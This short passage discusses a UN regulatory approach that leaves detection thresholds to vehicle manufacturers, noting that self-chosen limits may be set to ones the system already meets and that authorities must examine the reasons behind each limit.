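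The UN approach sets no common detection threshold, which makes it harder to tune a detector to one fixed test. But a manufacturer that chooses its own metrics and limits can choose ones that its system already meets. The authority therefore has to examine why the manufacturer chose each limit as well as whether the system meets it. Monitoring vehicles in service is a further check, but it can reveal a bad limit only after the vehicles are on the road.
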